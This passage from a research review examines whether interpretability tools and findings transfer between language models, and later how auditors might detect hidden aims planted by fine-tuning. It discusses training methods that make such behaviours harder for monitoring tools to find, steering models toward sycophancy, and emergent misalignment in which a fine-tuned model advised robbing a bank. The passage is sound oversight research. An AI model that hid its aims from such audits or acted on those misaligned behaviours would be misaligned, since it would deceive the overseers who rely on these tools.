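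The main evidence came from 1,024 pictures paired with captions. For each pair, the researchers found the ten most similar pictures according to an image model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model. If the two lists had three pairs in common, the score was 0.3. More capable language models had higher scores when compared with the image models.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is another common measure. Researchers put one model's activations into a table $X$, with one row per input and one column per dimension, and the other model's activations into a table $Y$. They subtract the average from each column and calculate

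$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It stays the same if one model's coordinates are rotated or all its activations are doubled, and the models can have different numbers of dimensions.

With one dimension per model, CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' activations. If three inputs have activations of −1, 0 and 1 in the first model and −2, 0 and 2 in the second, CKA is 16 / (2 × 8) = 1. If the second model's activations are instead 1, −2 and 1, CKA is 0.

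*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that raw CKA scores exaggerate the similarity of large models. For a given number of inputs, even unrelated activations score higher when they have more dimensions. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck.

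To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs 200 times, so that a picture no longer went with its own caption, and recalculated the score each time. They took the level $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and rescaled the real score $s$ to

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. If researchers report the best score from many layers, they also have to take the best score from each shuffled version.

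After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability across 204 pairs of language and image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are becoming more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in the distances between them.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt even the agreement about neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 items, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, because nothing closer is available. When the team enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a picture of a car, an image model might find cars in the same pose, while a language model might find captions about the same make of car.

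Agreement stayed stable if the neighbourhood always contained the nearest 1% of items, however large the collection. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found the same with other pictures and captions. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues think the agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction is coarse. In Koepke and colleagues' own tests, recent language models that were better at reasoning also no longer agreed more with an image model.

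Some large-scale structure may still converge. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes an experiment in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) that joined all the items in each model by the shortest possible set of links. Larger models had more of these links in common.

This dispute is mostly about whether models of text resemble models of images. Language models resemble one another much more closely. Koepke and colleagues gave six of them descriptions of pictures and compared how the models ranked the similarity of pictures in the same category. The correlations between models were 0.94 to 0.98. That is strong evidence that language models from different families arrange the same texts similarly, though some of the agreement could come from the wording of the descriptions.

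In a smaller comparison, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four models reliably grouped concepts on related topics, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms that looked different on the page. The paper suggests that most of the similarity may come from which words occur together in the training text, and that this similarity depends partly on architecture.

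Even so, agreement about which texts are similar does not prove that two models share circuits.

### Whether reasoning differs more than input processing

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether models stay similar to one another all the way through the network. They gave 16 language models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The main averages come from 91 pairs of models with up to 14 billion parameters, and two larger models served as a check.

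Usama and Chang split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They concluded that findings about how models process their input should transfer to other architectures, but findings about reasoning in late layers probably will not. If they are right, the findings that transfer best are the least useful for detecting deception or dangerous plans.

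In the paper's control experiment, models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, while trained models averaged 0.612. Models that have learned nothing can therefore score almost as high as 0.875, so that figure is not evidence that trained models have learned the same thing.

The inflation that Gröger and colleagues described may be part of the reason, because the experiment used 800 inputs and activations with thousands of dimensions. But it cannot be the whole reason, since untrained models still scored 0.592 and trained ones 0.435 on a nearest-neighbour measure, which inflates far less. Unrelated models would score below 0.01 on that measure. Random weights probably preserve much of the similarity between inputs, so two untrained networks can both place similarly worded questions close together.

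Usama and Chang infer that training makes models less similar. That could be true of their activations overall even if the models learn many of the same features. CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which activations vary most, so two models could share thousands of weaker features and still have a low score. In GPT-2, stable SAE features depended on training, which suggests that a measure of individual features can detect learned structure that CKA misses.

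The low CKA for late layers, 0.274, is doubtful for other reasons. It is hard to reconcile with the 0.917 that the same paper reports for deep layers in another comparison. The dividing point is also questionable, because a probe might predict success from how easy a question looks, long before the model has settled on an answer.

Usama and Chang also recorded activations only at the last token of the question, before the models had written anything. Models do much of their reasoning on a mathematics problem while they write out the steps, so the experiment missed most of it. Late layers prepare the next token, so their activations could differ because the models have different vocabularies or begin their answers differently. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the drop shrank from 0.60 to 0.52.

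In another test, Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict one model's success and applied it to a second model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the related directions from a model's activations changed only 1.5% of its answers, or 5.5% in a larger test. They think models share information about correctness but hardly use it. But the probe barely beat guessing, so it could have missed the information that the models do use.

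Outside mathematics, models tended to be more similar on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most of them solved. In mathematics, they were more similar on easy problems (CKA of 0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that successful models resemble one another in mathematics because arithmetic has few correct methods. But networks that share a method can still differ in the details, such as the speeds of rotation they use for clock arithmetic.

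Simple input processing plausibly transfers better between models than reasoning does, but the best evidence for this is that Wang and colleagues found closer matches for simple features than for complex ones. Researchers don't yet know whether models share the circuits they reason with. A better test would follow the models while they write, compare each stage with untrained models, and check whether disabling corresponding parts changes their answers in the same way.

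### How much models share, by type of structure

The answer depends on the type of structure and on how different the models are.

| Type of structure | How much separately trained models share | Largest difference in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| Simple circuits, such as induction | Nearly always present, though the position and components vary | Architecture |
| Features for single words, punctuation and grammar | Most of them | Architecture, with the same training text |
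| Which texts resemble each other | Much of it among language models, but only the coarse pattern between text and images | Model family and medium |
| Complex features | Often the same theme, but with different patterns of activation | Architecture, with the same training text |
| Individual neurons | About 1–5% | Random seed |
| Choice among equally good solutions | Varies between training runs | Random seed |
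| Circuits for reasoning in late layers | Unknown | Model family, with an unreliable measure |

As Chughtai and colleagues define the terms, strong universality is approximately true of the simplest features and circuits in language models, but false for single neurons and for tasks that allow several equally good solutions. Weak universality has more support, since even the Clock and the Pizza algorithms turned out to be versions of one method.

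A researcher studying a new language model can reasonably expect to find an induction circuit. Finding a feature connected with deception in one model is only a good reason to look for a similar feature in another, because the studies that compared individual features across architectures used small models trained on the same text.

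## Whether tools built on some models work on new ones

Even if two models share many features, a tool made for one may not work on the other. Researchers can find out by trying the tool on both. The easiest case is a model from the same lineage.

### From a base model to its fine-tuned versions

Developers usually train a base model to continue text, then fine-tune it into a chat model that follows instructions. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. They then replaced the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Mistral's chat model had a prediction loss of 1.70 with its real activations, 1.78 with its own SAE and 1.80 with the base model's SAE. Setting the activations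 to zero raised the loss to 10.37.

By this measure, the base SAE was almost as good as one made for the chat model. But its reconstructions explained 61% of the variation in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat SAE. The difference hardly affects the prediction of ordinary text, but it could include something that only the chat model does.

The team also found that SAEs from the other version reconstruct some activations very badly. These activations are far larger than the rest, make up fewer than 1% of the total, and occur mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. The main comparison left them out. Training Mistral's base SAE a little further, on 5 million of the chat model's activations, fixed the problem and made it about as good as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million.

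The other exception was Gemma v1 2B, where the SAEs did not transfer at all. Fine-tuning had changed this model's weights unusually much, but many of its features probably survived. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) matched features from SAEs trained on the base and fine-tuned versions, then filtered out about half of the pairs. The remaining features scored 0.84 on a measure of how similarly they are arranged in the two versions, compared with 0.008 for random pairings.

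Later work mostly agrees that base SAEs transfer. *Gemma Scope* (2024) tested its base-model SAEs on 1,024 responses written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They raised the prediction loss only slightly more than SAEs made for the chat version. The paper suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its old features, and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next word. If so, prediction loss is a poor way to check for new features, because they barely affect it.

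Prediction loss can also mislead because it depends on the test text. In *Llama Scope* (2024), an SAE trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B raised the loss by 0.162 in that model but by only 0.090 in the chat version. The smaller increase doesn't necessarily mean the SAE fit the chat version better, because the text in that test may have been easier to predict from the SAE's imperfect reconstructions of the activations.

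Late layers seem to change most. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The base model's SAEs worked on the instruction-tuned version at five layers but not at the deepest one tested. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma 3 model separately on four tasks and ran the same texts through it before and after. The activations looked almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96, but when Chopra passed them through the original SAE, the similarity between the two sets of feature strengths fell as low as 0.557 in layer 22 of 26.

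Both figures can be right. If two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.96, the part of the new one at right angles to the old has

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} = 0.28$$

of its length. SAE features switch on only above a threshold, so a shift of that size can turn many of them on or off. It is hard to tell whether the fine-tuned model now represents the text differently or the SAE misreads the shifted activations. Either way, researchers should recheck labels on a fine-tuned model even if the SAE still reconstructs it well.

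Lineages also include compressed models, in which developers set many weights to zero to save computation. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) removed half the weights of a Gemma 3 model in two ways. The existing SAE left 1.1% of the variation unexplained in the full model, 2.4% after pruning with a method called Wanda, and 7.7% after removing the smallest weights.

### Coverage by lineage

If tools transfer within lineages, researchers could count lineages instead of models. Suppose the 200 models in the illustrative budget descend from ten base models, each with 19 fine-tuned versions. A full study of a base model costs 10 units, and checking its tools on one version costs 0.5. A whole lineage then costs

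$$10 + 19 \times 0.5 = 19.5$$

units, so a budget of 100 reaches five lineages, or half of all the models.

This figure counts the models on which the tools work, which is not the same as coverage. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, point out that many behaviours of interest first appear during fine-tuning. A study of the base model can't explain those. If finding out what fine-tuning changed takes another unit of the budget for each version, the budget covers 49 models, or about a quarter. That is still about five times as many as ten separate studies would cover, so lineages are worth using where they exist. But when a developer trains a new base model, the lineage ends and researchers need tools that work across separately trained models.

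### Maps between separately trained models

The simplest way to connect two separately trained models, even if they have different numbers of dimensions, is to run the same text through both and fit an affine map from one model's activations to the other's. The map multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant. A feature's direction $v$ is a difference between two activations, so the constant cancels and the direction in the second model is $Wv$.

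Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used such maps to move an SAE's weights from a smaller model to a larger one. The transferred SAE still needed further training, but starting from it cut the compute needed to train an SAE for the larger model by up to 50%.

Adapters of this kind can also let one model describe another's features. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to describe an SAE feature in words when they added the feature's direction to the model's activations. On a broad sample of the model's own features, its descriptions agreed with existing ones 52% of the time. The team then fitted affine maps from two smaller Gemma 3 models to the 27B model so that it could describe their features too.

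For the 1B model, agreement was 18.2%, slightly better than the 17.6% the small model achieved after training to describe its own features. For the 4B model, agreement fell from 37.6% to 32.8%. The map needs no labelled features from the smaller model, which saves a lot of work, but most of the resulting descriptions disagreed with the existing ones. All three models also come from one developer and share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

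### One dictionary for four models

Ognev and colleagues train a single dictionary on several models, so they don't have to match features from separate SAEs. Their September 2026 system, SharedSAE, covers Llama 3.2, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, which are base models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from different developers.

The first problem is that the models split text differently. One might read "1989" as a single token and another as "198" and "9". The alignment procedure compares the current piece of text in each model and lengthens the shortest until all the pieces match. It then records each model's activation at the end of its piece. About 93% of pieces matched as single tokens. The procedure failed on only nine of about 11,500 passages, and those nine contained very long numbers or scripts such as Khmer.

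Each model has its own encoder, which turns an activation into the strengths of 32,768 numbered features, and its own decoder, which turns those strengths back into an activation. A feature has the same number in every model but a different direction in each. In an early version of the dictionary, for example, feature 8319 responded to the word "free" in all four models.

For each piece of text, the models jointly select 128 features. To stop models with large activations from dominating, the system first divides each model's list of strengths by the length of the list as a vector. Suppose two models have to select two of three features. One gives them strengths of 300, 400 and 0, and the other gives 0, 3 and 4. Adding these would select the first two features, whatever the second model had found. Dividing by the lengths, 500 and 5, gives

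$$(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.6,\ 1.4,\ 0.8)$$

so the second and third features win. When the team tried the raw strengths, Gemma accounted for 93% of the vote.

In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model alone selects the features. This prepares the dictionary for normal use, when a researcher runs only the model under study. Each decoder is trained to rebuild its own model's activations both from that model's feature strengths and, separately, from those of the other models.

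The finished dictionary explained 80.3% of the variation in the four models' activations, on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. The 96.6% figure is the ratio of these two numbers.

To attach a new model, the team freezes everything else and trains only an encoder and a decoder for it, guided by the features that the original models select. They tested this by leaving out each of the four models in turn and attaching it afterwards. On average, the attached models kept 97.9% of what their own SAEs explained, and attaching each one took less than 50 minutes on one graphics processor. Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B did as well attached as with its own SAE, and so did the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose base version was already in the dictionary. When the team trained only a decoder, as Wu and Che do for their reference features, Gemma kept 79.5% instead of 98.4%.

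Some of the agreement between models comes from the training objective. When Ognev and colleagues stopped rewarding the system for reconstructing one model's activations from another's feature strengths, its reconstruction of each model's activations from that model's own feature strengths hardly changed. But the share of variation in one model's activations explained by another's feature strengths fell from 60% to 4%, and the typical correlation between two models' strengths for the same feature fell from 0.87 to 0.70. A high correlation after joint training is therefore weaker evidence for universality than the same correlation between separately trained SAEs.

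However, the models must have had a lot in common already, so the training objective can't have created all of the similarity. A plain linear map between two models' raw activations explained 61% of the variation without a dictionary, compared with 73% for the shared dictionary in the same test.

The evidence about labels is more limited. The team tested descriptions of 100 features, and a single shared description was clear enough to pass their threshold in only 10.6% of cases. Separate SAEs did no better, so automatic labelling is probably at fault. A description that was clear in at least one model usually worked in the others too. Scores for how well a description fits a feature had correlations above 0.9 between models, but scores for the feature's effect on behaviour had a correlation of only 0.37. An auditor could reuse a label to find where a feature is active, but should test the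 feature's effect again in each model.

### One pair of adapters per model

The Universal Activation Bus, which Kim and colleagues published in August 2026, connects models through a shared space without first dividing their activations into features. Connecting 15 models directly would take 15 × 14 = 210 maps, one for each direction between each pair. With a shared space, each model needs only one map into the space and one out of it, for a total of 30.

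Both are linear adapters. The system puts a model's activations on a standard scale, and the first adapter converts them to 3,072 dimensions. A small network used for all the models then maps them into the shared space. To get back to a model's activations, the system reverses these steps. Training uses four source models (from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families) and has three aims: to reconstruct each model's activations, to reconstruct them from the other models' activations, and to place the same text close together in the shared space whichever model processed it.

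Adding a new model leaves the existing components unchanged. The new model's two adapters learn from unlabelled text to reconstruct its activations and to match the average position of the source models in the shared space. Tools built in that space should then work on the new model immediately.

Kim and colleagues trained nine probes on the four source models and applied them unchanged to a new model, OLMo-2-7B. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes averaged 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the source models. Probes trained separately on each source model averaged 0.963, about the same as the shared probes.

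The bias probe worked much worse on OLMo than the average suggests. It scored 0.853, which means it ranked about 15% of pairs wrongly, compared with 1–4% in the source models. The refusal and sentiment probes offset this in the average by scoring higher on OLMo than on any source model.

The probes also measure less than their names suggest. The bias probe separates questions that lack the information needed to answer them from those that include it. The refusal probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the sycophancy probe separates "are you sure?" prompts from a test's baseline prompts. All of them classify the text a model reads. They don't detect whether the model is about to give a biased answer, refuse or flatter the user, which is what a safety auditor would want to know.

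The team also translated activations into the space of Qwen2.5-7B and applied a natural language autoencoder made for that model. A classifier then used the written descriptions to predict which of nine categories the original text belonged to. It was right 95.3% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B itself and 84.9% for OLMo. Nearly all of the drop came from the sentiment category, where the classifier recognised only 6% of OLMo's examples, although the sentiment probe worked well on OLMo. So even after a model has joined successfully, each tool needs to be checked on it separately.

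Shared information can also lead to different behaviour. Kim and colleagues inserted one model's translated activation into another model's upper layers, and the next-token predictions mostly matched the receiving model's own. For example, Qwen still introduced itself as Qwen when given an activation from Llama. However, the experiment replaced only the activation at the last token, which favours the receiving model.

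### The models that failed the screen

All these results come from models that passed the compatibility check, which tests how well a linear map matches texts between a candidate and a reference model. Kim and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B as the reference and kept candidates that scored above 50%, compared with about 0.02% for guessing.

| Candidate | Texts matched correctly | Decision |
|---|---|---|
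| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | Kept |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | Kept |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9% | Kept |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | Kept |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | Rejected |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | Rejected |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | Rejected |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | Rejected |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | Rejected |

More than half of these candidates failed, including models from Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The team later attached ten more models, with up to 14.8 billion parameters. All ten aligned well, but they all came from the four source families. The team also left out each of its five main models in turn, trained the shared space without it and attached it afterwards. This worked for all five families, but the five models were Llama itself and the four that had passed the screen.

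The reason for the failures is unknown. Kim and colleagues show only that these models have no simple linear correspondence with Llama. Using Qwen as the reference gave the same split, so Llama is not the outlier.

The rejected models may organise information differently, or a few extremely large activations may distort the fit, just as they caused problems for the SAEs that Kissane and colleagues moved between base and chat models. The Apertus-8B result looks more like the second explanation. A map from Llama explained 30% of the variation in Apertus-8B's activations, but the reverse map did far worse than always guessing the average. Researchers could test this explanation by removing the largest activations and repeating the screen.

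Other results also suggest that a model can fail the screen without having different features. Gemma-3-1B worked well in SharedSAE, although it is smaller than the rejected Gemma and the team used a later layer. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a shared feature space across Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. A rejected model might need a better map, which would be an engineering problem.

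For now, it still limits coverage. The illustrative budget paid for four reference models and 120 attached ones, with 80% of each carrying over, and reached 50%. If only four in nine of the other 196 models could be attached, there would be 87 of them. After attaching those, researchers could afford one more full study, for a total of about

$$4 + 0.8 \times 87 + 1 \approx 75$$

model-equivalents, or 37%. The nine candidates were not a random sample, so the real proportion could be much higher or lower. But at least the screen would stop researchers from wasting money on models that don't fit.

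### Finding what does not transfer

A shared dictionary is poorly suited to finding what makes one model different. SharedSAE searched 32,768 features for ones that respond in only one model and found 24. The four models could still differ much more than this, because the training rewards features that all of them can use.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, built a dictionary to find features that two models don't share. Their method adapts the crosscoder, a single dictionary that learns to reconstruct two models at once. A standard crosscoder favours shared features, since each one reduces the error in both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken divided theirs into three parts: features only the first model can use, features only the second can use, and features both can use. Anthropic's article about this work, *A “diff” tool for AI* (March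 2026), compares this design to a bilingual dictionary with separate sections for words that have no translation.

Features that models share can be used to transfer tools between them. The researchers took a direction that makes Llama-3.1-8B sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder, and expressed it as a combination of shared features. They rebuilt it from Qwen3-8B's directions for those features and added the result to Qwen's activations. Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way.

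The separate parts contained features that researchers would have missed by studying only the other model. In Qwen, one feature controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced propaganda. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it made the model assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so there is less evidence that the feature shapes Llama's normal answers.

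In another comparison, researchers found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that makes it refuse requests for copyrighted text. They had not known about this difference beforehand. When they amplified the feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, the researchers transferred it to the other with a separately fitted linear map and tested whether it had the same effect on behaviour. The main political features and the copyright feature all received the highest possible exclusivity score. This shows only that the second model has no matching direction. Llama may still have learned the Party's positions and represent them in another way.

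The method is better for finding candidate differences between two models than for measuring how much they differ. The researchers decide in advance how much of the dictionary to reserve for each model, so there will always be "exclusive" features, even if the models are nearly identical. Most of the exclusive features they found did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. On artificial data with known answers, the divided dictionary recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but usually produced more false positives.

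Results also varied between runs. The Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, in two or three. An auditor who ran the comparison once could easily miss a narrow feature. Anthropic had not yet tried the method on frontier models.

### What a test on frontier models would have to show

SharedSAE and the bus both use small open models and read one layer of each, mostly on ordinary English text. Frontier models are far larger, and much of their riskiest behaviour happens during long tasks in which they reason and use tools. Good results on small models justify trying the method on frontier models, but a convincing test would need to cover models of that size, more layers, and text from these long tasks.

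To test whether tools work on new models, researchers would have to name the target models in advance and report every failure. If they drop incompatible models first, the results describe only the compatible ones. They should also finish the tools before the target model exists, since an auditor would have to use tools built before the model being audited.

The shared space would need enough capacity to represent what is new in a large model. The bus has 3,072 dimensions, and mapping Qwen3-14B's activations into it and back preserved only 59% of their variation. Yet the model still matched texts almost perfectly. Researchers therefore can't use matching to find what is missing, and would have to study the residual as well.

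A wider shared space is feasible. If a frontier model and the shared space each have 10,000 dimensions, the model's two linear adapters contain 200 million numbers in total. A shared dictionary is much harder to scale. SharedSAE saves labelling work but not storage, because it has as many parameters as four separate SAEs. The earlier estimate of 300 billion numbers for 30 million features covered only the decoder for one layer, and the encoder doubles that to 600 billion.

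The test should use rare behaviour to compare each transferred tool with one built for the target model. Suppose 100 out of a million transcripts contain real misbehaviour. A tool that finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest gives reviewers about 1,000 false alarms. If transfer raises that rate to 1%, they get about 10,000. Only the first tool would be practical, even though the two tools' average scores might be almost the same.

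Finally, changing the transferred feature would have to change the target model's behavior, at several layers and in the middle of long tasks. For most frontier models, only the developers could run this test, but they would not have to share activations with each other. A company could download a frozen shared space and the reference models' positions in it for a set of public texts, then fit its own adapters privately. It could then publish the scores, including those for tools that failed.

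## Whether findings about misaligned behaviour carry over

Most of the tools that have worked on new models detect ordinary properties of text, such as its topic or sentiment. Misaligned behaviour is a harder test because it is usually rare, and it may appear only in the newest model or be peculiar to that model. A dictionary shared between models is most likely to miss features that are rare or specific to one model.

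One reason is that a shared dictionary has a limited number of entries, and training fills them with the features that most reduce total reconstruction error. Suppose the last free entry could represent either a feature that four models share, active on one token in 1,000, or a feature that only one model has, active on one token in 100,000. If both matter equally to reconstruction when active, the common feature reduces the error by 4 × 100 = 400 times as much. Training will give the entry to the common feature, even if the rare one makes a model conceal its mistakes.

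The training text makes this worse, because ordinary web pages may never activate a feature that is active only when an AI agent decides whether to report a failed test.

### The reference feature atlas

Wu and Che therefore look for misbehaviour in what the shared dictionary leaves out. They tested their system, the reference feature atlas, on five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families. They built two atlases, each from four of the models, and used the remaining model as the new one. This was Mistral for one atlas and Qwen for the other.

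An encoder reads the activations of all four panel models on the same text and produces one list $z$ of strengths for 65,536 features. As in SharedSAE, each panel model has its own decoder. To attach a new model, Wu and Che freeze the encoder and fit one more linear decoder, $D$. This splits the new model's activation $h$ into two parts:

$$h = Dz + r$$

The features of the panel account for $Dz$, and $r$ is the residual. A second, smaller SAE then learns features from the residuals alone.

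The encoder never receives the new model's activations, so $z$ contains only what the panel models represent when they process the text. If the new model has an aim that no panel model has, most of the evidence for that aim must be in $r$.

The atlas reconstructed Qwen's activations far worse than those of the four models in its panel. When Wu and Che replaced the panel models' activations with the atlas's reconstructions, prediction loss rose by between 0.02 and 0.10. For Qwen it rose by 1.04, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell to about a third of its usual value ($e^{-1.04} \approx 0.35$). On the other atlas, Mistral's loss rose by 0.27. Qwen was in the panel for that atlas, and its loss rose by only 0.05, so its activations are not unusually hard to reconstruct by this measure.

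Some of Qwen's poor fit may come from fitting only a decoder, which also worked much less well for Gemma in SharedSAE.

To test whether the atlas could reveal a hidden aim, Wu and Che fine-tuned copies of Mistral and Qwen to advertise an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to defend the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles, or to promote the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then ranked the residual features by how much more active they were in transcripts that showed the aim than in control transcripts. A feature matching the planted aim ranked first in all six paired runs, three random seeds for each model. In the fine-tuned Mistral models, the best matching feature ranked 12th on average with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder.

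This is a good result for the method, but the aims turned up in the residual, the part of the model that did not transfer. No label from the panel identified them, because Wu and Che had chosen aims that the panel lacked. The panel could only help by accounting for everything else.

That still narrows the search. On ordinary text, the residual SAE had 2,939 working features for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen, compared with 65,536 entries in each atlas, so an auditor would have to interpret only about 4% as many features for Mistral and 10% as many for Qwen. However, Wu and Che limited the residual dictionary to 8,192 features, so it could have left out some features.

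The shared features did work on the new models for refusal, a behaviour that chat models generally have. Wu and Che amplified atlas features connected with refusing harmful requests in the two new models. Mistral's refusal rate on such requests rose from 28% to 58%, and Qwen's from 74% to 98%. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

### What the planted aims leave open

The ranking needs transcripts in which the model already pursues its aim. In this experiment, the altered models did so in every answer to the test prompts, and anyone who read a few would have noticed the dessert. A real auditor might have no such transcripts, or might not know which ones to compare.

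The comparison with the other tools may not be fair either. For the Mistral model that advertised the dessert, 59% of the tokens used to train the residual SAE came from transcripts of this behaviour. The ordinary SAE and the crosscoder were trained on 400 million tokens, and a few hundred transcripts could be only a tiny share of those. The atlas might therefore owe part of its advantage to the training text. Wu and Che think the advantage comes from removing the shared features, which would otherwise take up places in the dictionary. Training an ordinary SAE on the same transcripts would help test this.

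Suppressing the six most relevant residual features during generation reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to zero. The matched control prompts could not show whether this damaged the model, because they measured only how often the aim appeared in unrelated answers, and that rate was already zero. Wu and Che acknowledge that such interventions can make answers generic.

They also found a group of features in Qwen's residual that nobody had planted. These features were connected with emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and arguments that put public order above individual rights. On prompts chosen for this purpose, suppressing the group reduced refusals to discuss political topics from 100% to 64%, and law-and-order framing from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 questions about subjects such as mathematics and cooking hardly changed.

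This is closer to a real audit, and the result is consistent with Jiralerspong and Bricken's finding of a political feature that appeared only in a later Qwen model. But the four panel models all came from Western developers. If the panel had included another model with training similar to Qwen's, the atlas might have absorbed these features, leaving a residual that looked normal. There is also no list of Qwen's real peculiarities to check the audit against, so we can't tell how many it missed.

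### How training can hide a behaviour

Wu and Che's planted aims came from fine-tuning at the end of an otherwise ordinary training process. *The Model Organism Lottery* suggests that this made the aims easier to find. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 models with about a billion parameters each, based on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They taught each model one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in conversations about the military.

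They used seven training methods. Six further train a finished model on example conversations, invented documents, or pairs of answers with one marked as better, each with or without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, which is more realistic, changes some of the answer pairs in the model's original training data, so that the behaviour develops while the model learns everything else.

A model that constantly talks about submarines is easier to detect than one that mentions them occasionally. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Nearly all the variants came within six percentage points of the realistically trained model.

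Tools still found the behaviour much more easily in some models than in others. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time in the realistically trained models. With activation oracles and steering, those models were among the two hardest to read for essentially every behaviour and base model. But when the behaviour was the preference for Italian food, they were not as hard to read with the logit lens, which converts activations directly into likely words.

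The team made 96 further models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers. The activation oracle identified the behaviour in only 16.3% of cases in the students, and in 5.6% when the teacher had learned from pairs of answers. A possible explanation is that the original fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the teacher, whereas the student sees only the teacher's ordinary-sounding answers.

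The experiments produced no simple ranking of training methods. Mixing in unrelated data made the behaviour clearly harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons and clearly easier in two others. Changing the source of the training data also mattered, even when the behaviour and the method stayed the same. Some rankings differed between OLMo and Gemma, so a tool that works well on a behaviour in one model may do badly on the same behaviour in another. The order of the training data mattered much less, though the team tested this only for the false facts about cakes.

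Wu and Che's perfect record could therefore depend on how they planted the aims in their models. They used fine-tuning, and the models showed the aim every time. An aim that developed during training and appeared only occasionally might rank much lower. The atlas also relies on SAEs, which Szablewski and colleagues left out of their main results because they got so little usable signal from them.

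Researchers could test this directly, because the lottery's models are public. They could attach fine-tuned, realistically trained and distilled versions of the same behaviour to an atlas, and compare where the behaviour ranks in each residual. The result would still be about small models with harmless quirks. Szablewski and colleagues also changed only one stage of training, and they expect behaviours learned earlier to be harder to detect.

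### A common direction for emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a better test of whether findings about misbehaviour carry over, since nobody would expect unrelated models to share a feature for Lunaria Mousse. It occurs when researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, and the model becomes malicious on other subjects too. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. If this change always involved the same internal direction, researchers who had found that direction in one model would know what to look for in the next.

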